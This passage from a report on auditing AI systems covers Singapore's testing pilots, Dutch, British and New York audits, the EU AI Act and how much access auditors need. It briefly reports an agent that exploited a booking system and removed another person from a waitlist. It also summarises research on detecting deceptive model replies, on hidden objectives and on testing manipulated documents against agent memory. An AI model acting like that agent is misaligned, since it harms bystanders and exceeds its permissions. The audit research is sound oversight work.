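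One of the applications tested was Savos, a hiring tool from impress.ai. It scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat, choosing follow-up questions without human involvement. The testing firm Asenion found that the developers had not built it for outside testing. Testers could reach the main feature only by logging in as a user, so the two companies had to write special software to connect the tests. Each reply also depended on the conversation so far, which made it hard to restart an interview and repeat a test under the same conditions.

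Asenion stopped testing a type of risk as soon as one attack succeeded, and rated that risk high. Otherwise it continued until it could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of attacks would succeed, which takes about 300 unsuccessful attacks in a row. This method saves effort when a customer needs only a pass or fail result, but the customer cannot tell from a fail whether attacks succeed half the time or once in 250 attempts. A pass covers only attacks like those Asenion tried.

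To test for bias, Asenion fed the résumé scorer invented résumés and calculated impact ratios as New York's Local Law 144 requires. It added a set of résumés that matched the make-up of Singapore's population, since the New York figures might not reflect the people the tool would affect in Singapore. The project took four months, a month longer than the sandbox now allows. impress.ai spent about 100 hours and Asenion about 120, according to *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*.

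The other application, from Earlybird, uses agents to read invoices, sort transactions and match them with bank records. It stores earlier decisions and skips the analysis when it recognises a recurring payment. This saves time, but a wrong classification stored in memory could be repeated every month. Knovel Engineering therefore had to test both whether the agent read a manipulated document correctly and whether that document could affect later work.

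Knovel used about 100 anonymised documents in a staging environment and blurred or rotated some of them to imitate bad phone pictures. It spent 25 days on the project, while Earlybird spent three. In *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, the companies report that the system worked reliably under realistic conditions and that isolated manipulated documents did not affect later work. They say only that the memory tests showed the importance of human oversight and several layers of checks. They publish no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the memory caused a problem.

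In October 2026 IMDA released a separate starter kit for testing agents, developed with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI. Testers who follow it check whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee describes a case in Australia in which someone asked an agent to book a gym class, and in the process it exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only for a booking could have recorded this as a success.

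## What changes when a public authority audits, or the law requires an audit?

Every company in Singapore's pilot had volunteered, and the deployer and the tester kept the results to themselves. A public authority can sometimes audit an organisation that has not volunteered, choose which system to examine and publish the results. How much of this it does depends on how the government uses its power. The Dutch state auditor routinely examines government bodies. The British data protection regulator audited the makers of recruitment software with their consent. New York City requires employers to hire a private auditor.

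### Nine government algorithms, chosen by the auditor

The Netherlands Court of Audit began with a trial. In January 2021 it published a framework of requirements for algorithms, which the government had lacked, and tested whether it was useful, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for state audit offices. The Court developed the framework in consultation with many government organisations, then applied it to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

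The Court published the results on 18 May 2022, together with its yearly audit of the ministries. The Dutch justice ministry cites article 7.14 of the Government Accounts Act of 2016 as the basis for that yearly audit. The Court reports as external auditor, and parliament uses the report to decide whether to approve a minister's financial management.

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report by the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains how the cases were chosen. The Court started from an inventory it had made for the 2021 study and added systems from media reports, the national ombudsman, a survey of AI in public services and its own audit teams. From this list it picked algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. AstraZeneca's auditors had no inventory, so they had to let the business suggest projects.

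Six of the nine algorithms failed, but the Court warns against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole. The Court set out to find problems, so its results do not show how common they are.

The algorithms also had to be in use. The Court had originally wanted to examine a model that selected applications for state benefits for manual checks, but the benefits office had stopped using it in July 2020, so it was not among the nine algorithms the Court tested against the framework. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory, and the Court calls the model the best-known Dutch example of a biased algorithm.

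Seven of the nine algorithms the audit covered were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the rules for a benefit. The two complex ones were image recognition software that checks passport photographs and the police's Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), which learns from past data where and when crime is likely. All three algorithms that passed were simple. The audit therefore shows more about how agencies manage software in general than about machine learning.

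The agency had to explain how it limited each risk in the framework and supply documents to support the explanation. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent their assessment to the agency for comment, considered any further documents and rated the safeguards again. An ineffective safeguard meant that the remaining risk was high, unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. One high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail an algorithm.

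The auditors gathered evidence from documents, conversations and what they observed during those conversations. Agencies also let them inspect the models, and the auditors could usually understand broadly how the models worked. But the Court does not report running the models on test cases or comparing their outcomes for different groups, so this was mainly a process audit.

### What the Dutch auditors could not find out

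The algorithms that passed the audit are used to help decide whether people are medically fit to drive, to match traffic fines to addresses, and to send municipalities signals about welfare payments. The agency that collects the fines, for example, had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on service quality and regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

The three agencies responsible for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid to businesses failed mainly on IT security, because they could not adequately show who was able to open or change their algorithms. The police, the migration directorate and the office that checks passport photographs failed on several points.

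Because most of the nine agencies did not check for bias, the Court concluded that it could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged particular groups. It did not determine whether anyone was treated unfairly. The etami auditors had the same difficulty with the calibration tool, which kept no log. A state auditor may be able to demand every record an agency has, but if nobody has compared the outcomes for different groups, the auditor has to make the comparison or leave the question unanswered.

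The passport photograph software shows how reliance on a supplier can hinder an audit. The identity data office had outsourced the software's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm, so it could not check whether the software still worked properly. This was also the only one of the nine cases in which the Court could not see which characteristics the algorithm used. Neither the office nor its auditor would have known if the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often.

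### When the auditee rejects the criteria

All six failing algorithms stayed in use. In the interior ministry's reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the state secretary for digitisation describes asking the responsible information and privacy officers whether this was acceptable while the agencies fixed the problems. The officers thought it was, but they worked for the ministries and agencies that the Court had just criticised, so their assurance carries less weight than an outsider's would.

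The agency paying out pandemic aid argued that without its model, some struggling businesses would get no money or wait a long time for it. The migration directorate argued that without its algorithm, staff could search only for exact matches and might register the same person twice. The Court also acknowledges that switching off an algorithm carries risks. The identity data office quickly made some repairs, writing the privacy assessment it had lacked and setting requirements for its supplier.

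The pension agency objected that the framework was meant mainly for self-learning systems, while its own algorithm followed fixed rules. This is a weak defence because the Court had criticised the agency's control of access, which matters for any software that decides about pensions.

The police rejected the framework altogether. They argued that CAS makes predictions about areas, not individuals, and that the Court had applied the GDPR instead of the Dutch law on police data. The justice minister defended the second argument in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), a record of answers to parliament. The minister said that the two laws exclude each other, but that nobody could predict whether applying the right one would have changed the verdict.

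The legal objection has some force for the missing privacy assessment, because each law sets its own conditions for when one is necessary. It does not explain why the police had not checked for bias. The Court was concerned that if officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, CAS would predict more crime there. The minister replied that, to avoid this, CAS relies mainly on reports from the public, but conceded that those reports could also be biased and that the police were still investigating whether the data also included officers' own observations.

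The danger probably varies with the offence. A burglary usually leaves evidence, but whether teenagers on a street corner are a nuisance is a matter of judgement. At the time, 160 local police teams were using CAS for burglary and 71 for youth nuisance. Testing the predictions separately for each offence would have settled more than the exchange of letters did.

In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and urged the responsible minister to make both address the risks. The Court can recommend and publish, but it cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm.

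### Later Dutch audits

In February 2025 the state secretary told parliament that the Court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years, and that the agencies concerned already knew (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Advance notice gives an agency time to collect its records and to tidy them before the auditors see them.

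A broader survey in October 2024 gave the Court a better list of systems to choose from. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, about half without a proper risk assessment. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. An auditor relying on the register would therefore have missed almost all of them.

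Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Court's May 2026 audit of the justice ministry, covers another police algorithm, iTrechter. iTrechter searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns of suspicious behaviour that the police have defined in "profiles". When a vehicle matches a profile, officers decide whether to act on the hit. The Court looked at how one motorway team used it and checked 48 risks.

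The police fully or partly controlled most of these risks. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out a privacy assessment, which the Court says the law required because they process personal data on a large scale. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Court adds that about half of the profiles it examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when innocent members of a group often behave as a profile describes.

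The team did not record what happened after its hits, so nobody could calculate how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those turned up an offence. The calibration tool had the same gap, but in this case the police might stop drivers without good reason. The police also could not always show that iTrechter was secure, partly because its software was out of date. They had been planning to replace it for five years.

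iTrechter did better overall than CAS had, but the two are different systems, so the results do not show that the police improved after the first audit. In the same year's round, the Court also asked for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export controls, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*.

### British recruitment tools, audited by consent

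The ICO, the British data protection regulator, audited companies that develop and provide AI tools for recruitment to check whether they comply with data protection law. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes the audits as "consensual". The companies could have declined, but the ICO's invitation differed somewhat from Singapore's because the Data Protection Act 2018 also lets the ICO compel an organisation to undergo an assessment. A company may prefer to agree before it is compelled.

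The ICO's audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and led to 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. They covered tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes, so a chat-based interviewer like Savos would have been out of scope.

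The ICO's auditors found tools that inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and tools that let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics, according to BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some companies collected personal data they did not need or did too little to test accuracy. So the auditors found serious problems even at companies that had agreed to be audited. But the need for consent may have limited which companies they saw, since a developer with something to hide has the most reason to decline.

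The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation, according to ICO (2024). They were more receptive than the Dutch police were to their auditors, but accepting a recommendation doesn't mean carrying it out, and "partly accepted" can describe very different levels of agreement. The auditors would need to visit again to find out what the companies changed.

The ICO had a practical advantage over the Dutch auditors because it audited the developers. When a developer removes a discriminatory filter, the change applies to every employer that uses the tool, whereas an employer that discovers the filter may only be able to complain to its supplier. The ICO also published questions for organisations to ask before they buy such a tool. Similar questions could have helped the Dutch identity data office before it signed its contract.

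### New York's compulsory bias audits

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of any automated tool the law covers and to publish a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor normally pays the auditor, which raises questions about the auditor's independence.

The city's rules specify what an audit must report and which data it should use. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law therefore guarantees an audit, but an auditor who wants to see more than the required figures still depends on the employer and the vendor.

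The central figure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For example, if 500 women and 500 men apply for a job and the tool selects 150 women (30%) and 200 men (40%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

Many tools score candidates without selecting any. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all candidates. This measure can miss differences between groups among the highest scorers. If 100 women and 100 men apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all of them could be men.

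Audits can lack demographic data because applicants often do not have to state their sex or ethnicity. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met. They work at Eticas, a firm that has built software for these audits and analysed audits conducted under the law.

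A few missing answers can change the result considerably. Suppose that in the example 100 of the rejected women do not state their sex, while everyone else does. The auditor then counts only 400 women, of whom the tool selected 150, or 37.5%. The impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although the tool's decisions have not changed.

The auditor does not know whether the 100 people are women or men, but can calculate the extremes. If all of them are women, the ratio for women is 0.75. If all of them are men, the tool selected only a third of the men, and men are the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.89. The city's rules require the audit to state how many people it left out because their category was unknown. Readers would also need to know how many of those people the tool selected.

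An auditor might guess applicants' sex from their names, but the ICO has criticised this kind of inference. Wrong guesses also tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. If the guesses are wrong for 15% of the women and 15% of the men in the example, the selection rates move closer together, to 31.5% and 38.5%, because each guessed group includes people from the other. The ratio rises to 0.82, which is above the 0.8 level below which Lam and colleagues' criteria call for an explanation.

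**Pooled data.** An employer may have too few applicants for a useful audit, because small numbers make the ratio unreliable. The rules let it rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it has contributed its own data or never used the tool. The invented figures below show two ways pooling can mislead.

| Data | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
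| Employer A | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| A and B pooled | 380 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Employer C | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Employer D | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 1.00 |
| C and D pooled | 180 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

At employer A, the tool selects men twice as often as women, but A can publish a pooled ratio of 0.95 because employer B has many more applicants. Employers C and D each select women and men at the same rate. But most of the women applied to D, which selects few people of either sex, so the pooled ratio suggests a severe bias that neither employer has.

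A pooled ratio describes how a tool performed across a group of employers, but a job applicant wants to know how it performs at one of them. An auditor with pooled data should also publish each employer's ratio, or at least the range, and name the employers with too little data to judge.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. But the recruiters may still follow the score nearly every time, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

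An employer that reaches this conclusion publishes nothing. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses a tool that the law exempts, or is breaking the law.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although these breaches are unproven, two reviewers applying the same law should not differ by that much.

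The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Job applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them and so have no reason to complain, which makes complaints a poor way to find offenders. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller also criticised how the department received complaints, how little it investigated on its own initiative and how it reviewed the bias audits that employers produced. The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

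### Which problems legal power removes

The table compares the three approaches with the voluntary audits at etami, AstraZeneca and the companies in Singapore.

| Problem | Voluntary audits | Dutch Court of Audit | ICO | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee can refuse | Yes | No | Yes, but the ICO has powers in reserve | Not lawfully, if the law covers the tool |
| The auditee influences which systems are in scope | Often | No | By declining to take part | By deciding that the law does not apply |
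| Records are missing | Yes | Yes, especially bias checks | Yes, especially accuracy tests | Yes, especially demographic data |
| A supplier limits what the auditor sees | Yes, at AstraZeneca | Yes, for passport photographs | Less, because the ICO audited developers | Often, when the vendor holds the data |
| The public can see the results | Rarely | Yes, for each named system | In summary | Yes, if the employer complies |

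Only the Dutch approach deals with both refusal and the choice of cases, because the Court kept its own list and picked from it. New York's law is stricter on paper because it requires an audit of every covered tool, but the employer decides first whether a tool is covered, and may be the only one who ever does. A city could narrow this gap by requiring employers to declare every automated hiring tool they use, including those they consider exempt, and by checking a random sample of the declarations.

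Legal power helps much less when evidence is missing. An authority can punish a company for keeping no records, which may help the next auditor, but it cannot recover data that nobody collected. If a system is already in use, the authority often has to run tests to produce the evidence itself. Neither the Dutch audits nor New York's minimum analysis includes much testing of this kind.

Voluntary pilots also keep one advantage, because the parties can find out that a criterion is unclear before anyone's reputation depends on it. The police, by contrast, had reason to attack the Court's criteria because the verdict mattered to them. The Court's trial in 2021 was a chance to find unclear criteria early, though it evidently did not settle which privacy law applies to the police.

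### The EU's AI Act in late 2026

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements on data, records, accuracy and human oversight. As of early December 2026, companies do not yet have to meet them. Lawmakers have postponed the requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Most high-risk systems will not need an outside assessor under the EU AI Act. Article 43 has the developer of a hiring tool check its own system against the requirements. An outside body must assess some biometric systems if the official European standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them. It must also assess AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A company that sells the same hiring tool in Paris and New York can therefore check the tool itself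 against a broad set of requirements in Paris, but its New York customers will need an outside auditor for a much narrower question.

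## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. An auditor doesn't need to know how a hiring tool works to check whether it gives two nearly identical applications different scores, but that check won't show whether the developers knew about the difference. An auditor in a voluntary pilot has to negotiate for evidence, and even an authority that can demand it has to know what to ask for.

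### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access sees nothing inside the model. Grey-box access shows the auditor some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access shows all of them, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the activations (the intermediate results it computes for a particular input). "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

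Other researchers use the same labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box access" to mean access to the logs, the model's instructions and records of its actions, but nothing from inside the model. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could mean either, so listing the items the auditor will get is safer. The table does this for an invented tool that ranks job applicants.

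| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company has a rule about who approves changes to the tool | The tool behaves as its documents describe |
| Black-box queries | The tool scored two applications differently when only the applicant's sex changed | The developers knew about this |
| Output scores | Rejected women were closer to the cut-off than rejected men | The women's scores were low for a good reason |
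| Model internals | Someone could work out an applicant's sex from the model's activations | Recruiters follow the tool's ranking |
| Training data | Few past applicants in the data were over 50 | The finished model treats older applicants worse |
| Logs | The tool rejected 60% of applicants over 50 last month | It would have accepted them if they had been younger |
| Outcome records | The people whom the employer hired on the tool's advice did well | The people it rejected would have done badly |
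| Surrounding process | A manager approved the launch after a failed bias test | The tool's current error rate is acceptable |

The last row covers interviews, observation and everyday records. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists approval emails, request tickets and decision logs among the things an auditor might ask for. People write these while making a decision, so they can reveal doubts that a tidy design document leaves out.

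Outcome records are easy to forget because they are not part of the model. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) ranks access in seven levels, from process documents to the complete model. At the third level, the auditor can compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. To compare how often the tool was wrong about each group, the auditor needs the fourth level, which adds records of what happened to those people.

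Koshiyama and colleagues treat each level of access as including everything below it. In practice, access often doesn't follow that order. A company that uses another firm's model usually has its own logs but no weights, while the firm that built the model may have the weights but not know what happened to the people affected. An auditor who asks for "level five" could therefore receive a lot of technical material but no data on outcomes.

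### How many cases the auditor needs

Even the right records are of little use if there are too few of them. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, the auditor calculates the standard error of the gap:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 14 points. The interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out that the tool selects women and men at the same rate. With more people and the same selection rates, the interval narrows:

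| People in each group | Margin either way | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | −4 to 24 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 to 14 points |
| 19,000 | 1 point | 9 to 11 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The margin also depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the auditor has records of 1,000 men but only 50 women, it is still about 14 percentage points, and records of more men would hardly reduce it. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes the same difficulty in earlier research on fairness measures, where small samples caused the most problems when the groups were unequal in size.

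An auditor who can send queries could instead take 100 applications and submit each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the tool selects only the man's version in 12 cases, only the woman's in 2, and treats both versions alike in the other 86. The gap is again 10 points, but the margin is now about 7 points, so the interval runs from 3 to 17 and excludes zero. The margin is smaller because comparing each application with itself removes the chance differences between applicants.

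However, the paired test shows only whether the tool reacts to a name. Real women and men may also differ in ways the tool penalises, such as career breaks, and an auditor would need records of real applicants to measure the effect.

All these margins are valid only if the auditor chose the cases at random from the population of interest. If the auditee picked them, the estimate may be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

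### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can make up for another. For their fairness test, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier sorted cases into two classes using only five inputs. The researchers then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups.

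The study varied three things: how many of the classifier's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make (from 4 to 100), and its computing power, meaning the size of the auditor's own network. Larger networks reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. Among the larger networks, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Access to more layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

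The result makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

The finding about computing power is less likely to carry over to ordinary audits. An auditor with plenty of data can subtract one group's average from the other's in a spreadsheet, but the auditor in this experiment never had that much. With 100 queries, or 50 per group, subtraction would leave a margin of error of about 19 points in the hiring example. The networks were also trained on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and a real auditor rarely has anything comparable.

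**Detecting lies.** In another experiment, the auditor had to decide whether replies from four large language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. In the training examples, the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. Goyal and colleagues scored each lie detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie more suspicious than a random honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

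| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 examples, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 examples, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access mattered much more here than it did for fairness. On average, access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit by asking for access to that one layer.

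How much access an auditor needs also depends on the model. Detectors that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, which was also the only one where deeper layers kept improving detection. A regulator who set the required access based on tests of Gemma would probably set it too low for Mistral's model.

The detectors did far worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access to the layers, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it normally gives, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. More training examples usually made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. A model that deceives someone in real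 use may have had no such instruction, so an auditor who reports a score of 0.98 should say which lies it applies to.

In a separate task, Goyal and colleagues found that outputs alone may not reveal whether the auditee has answered honestly.

The fairness results come from tiny classifiers and synthetic data, so the exact trade-offs will not hold for a bank's credit model. The lie detection tests used real language models, but on a benchmark rather than everyday conversations. Still, as a general rule, it seems sound for an auditor to check whether more cases would answer the question before asking for deeper access.

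### Is black-box access enough?

By January 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced models had mostly received black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in a paper that month that this was too little for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor who sees no failure may not have tried the inputs that cause one. The auditor also cannot test a system's parts separately, for example to see whether a model is safe by itself or only because a filter catches its worst answers.

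They give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing in them does, the chatbot cannot be adapting its answers to that difference. This would be stronger evidence than any number of examples, but it is hard to obtain, because a detector that finds no trace of the user's politics may just be a poor one, as the results on unfamiliar lies suggest.

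A practising auditor who blogs as mathbabe replied a few weeks later in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The blogger argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the problem should find out why. An auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones that are easy to repair. On this view, how a model reasons also matters little as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

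This is persuasive for questions such as whether a lender rejects Black applicants more often. It is less persuasive when a system can give the right answer despite a fault, as when Changi General Hospital's application made correct recommendations based on wrong facts.

The two sides also mean different things by "black-box". Mathbabe uses all the available historical data on how a system treated actual people, obtained from the company or through a regulator. Casper and colleagues would count at least some of that data as outside-the-box access. An outsider who can only type questions into a chatbot has much less to work with. Both sides want real records, so their practical disagreement is mostly about access to weights and activations.

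Cen and Alur take a position between them. They say that documents alone are not enough and that an auditor needs at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the particular system under audit and works with any kind of model.

Goyal and colleagues' experiments support mathbabe's view on fairness gaps and Casper and colleagues' view on lies. But the experiments did not test several of the techniques that Casper and colleagues consider most valuable, including access to training data and fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Goyal and colleagues mention two earlier studies that bear on the question. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team that could only send queries did not. In the other, lie detectors that used a model's internals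 were only slightly better than those that did not.

In most pilots on applications like those in this report's earlier cases, an auditor can sensibly start by asking for query access and real decision records with outcomes. Access to model internals is worth the trouble when the claim is about something rare or concealed, such as a dangerous ability that ordinary queries do not reveal.

### Trade secrets and privacy as reasons to refuse

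Companies have good reason to keep their models secret. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and a leak could also make the model easier to misuse. Even ordinary query access can reveal information about a model or its training data. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and designs.

Companies have also used the argument to limit what the law requires. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The lie detection results are one counterexample, though they concern a model's internals rather than its source code.

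Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give auditors deeper access while limiting the risk of leaks:

- The company can build an interface through which the auditor runs analyses on the model without being able to copy it. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones.
- The auditor can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities in person.
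- Contracts and professional rules can punish an auditor who leaks. Financial auditors already work under such terms.

Each of these options has drawbacks. Nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible enough for a thorough audit but also secure, because an auditor could combine some harmless-looking requests to reconstruct the model. A secure room suits a large AI company better than a small supplier with one product. Leading AI companies have begun to admit some outside assessors, on terms the companies largely set themselves.

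Davis and colleagues point out that other industries also have trade secrets and still give auditors access. Under an international programme for auditing medical device makers, regulators get full access to the systems they audit. The comparison is fair, but those auditors usually have legal backing, whereas a company in a voluntary pilot can refuse access.

The secrecy argument is also much stronger for weights and source code, which reveal how a product works, than for counts of the women and men a tool selected, which reveal almost nothing a competitor could use. A company that withholds those counts on grounds of trade secrecy should have to explain why.

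Giving auditors raw decision records can put privacy at risk, because the records describe real people and the most useful ones often include sensitive details such as ethnicity. Zaccour and colleagues tested whether auditors can do without the raw records. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and one predicting healthcare coverage. In some simulations the auditor received only statistics for each group, and in others it received individual records, with or without the model's outputs.

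*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) reports that group statistics could work well even after the researchers added a little random noise to protect individuals, a method called differential privacy. Removing details from individual records was riskier, because auditors with incomplete data tended to underestimate disparities. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, tended to hide disparities altogether.

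Adding noise to published counts distorts selection rates most for small groups. Suppose a company changes each count by about three people. This shifts the selection rate by 0.3 percentage points for a group of 1,000 applicants, but by 15 points for a group of 20. A 15-point shift could conceal a serious disparity or create a false one.

Group statistics also limit an auditor to questions chosen in advance. An auditor who receives only totals for women and men cannot examine the results for women over 50. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want companies to publish such statistics as a minimum and to let auditors analyse the real records in a secure environment. They conclude that privacy does not justify withholding the data an audit needs. This seems right for a company that refuses both options, but someone still has to pay for the secure environment and decide who may use it.

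### When several organisations hold the evidence

Sometimes the auditee is willing to grant access but cannot, as with the systems AstraZeneca bought from other companies. A hospital might use a commercial language model to summarise patients' records and a second company's model to predict each patient's risk from the summary. The hospital has the records and the logs, and each supplier has its own model. If the summaries leave out a detail that the second model relies on, both models could pass when tested separately even though the hospital's predictions are wrong.

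Davis and colleagues reviewed research on what they call system integration audits, which look for this kind of fault. They distinguish three places where faults occur: between the components of one system, between a system and the setting where people use it, and between two or more AI systems. Only 58 of the 4,259 documents they found met their criteria.

Only 25.9% of the 58 discussed involving outside vendors, who mostly helped with the evidence. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach. When an audit concerned several AI systems, the auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately. The supplier and customer rarely worked together to trace a problem from one system to the other.

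The review appeared in 2026, but Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024, so it misses later work. It also covers mostly academic publications, and companies may do more auditing privately. Still, most of the documents it covers only proposed a method, so auditors have little practical experience to draw on.

In the hospital example, the auditor may not need either model's weights. Following 200 patients through the whole chain and comparing the original record, the summary and the prediction could be enough. For that, all three organisations must keep records that can be matched and let the auditor combine them. The hospital can secure this most easily when it signs its contracts.

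### A college that can see only the scores

Colleges in Canada and elsewhere use early warning systems to predict which students are at risk of not finishing, so that advisers can offer help. Colleges often buy these systems and see only their outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, examined what a college in that position can do about unfair predictions. They used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and imposed the kind of restrictions a vendor's contract would.

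The researchers tried six methods of correcting the scores without changing the model. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them, as implemented here, treated a group's size as a sign of disadvantage and favoured groups that were already better off. The title refers to cases where the fairness figures on a college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

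The study suggests that limited access hinders repairing a system more than finding its faults. The college knew which students had finished, so it could count the struggling students whom the system missed, but it could not change how the vendor's model scored them. The study covers only one college and simulated restrictions, so other colleges may get different results.

### What richer access revealed

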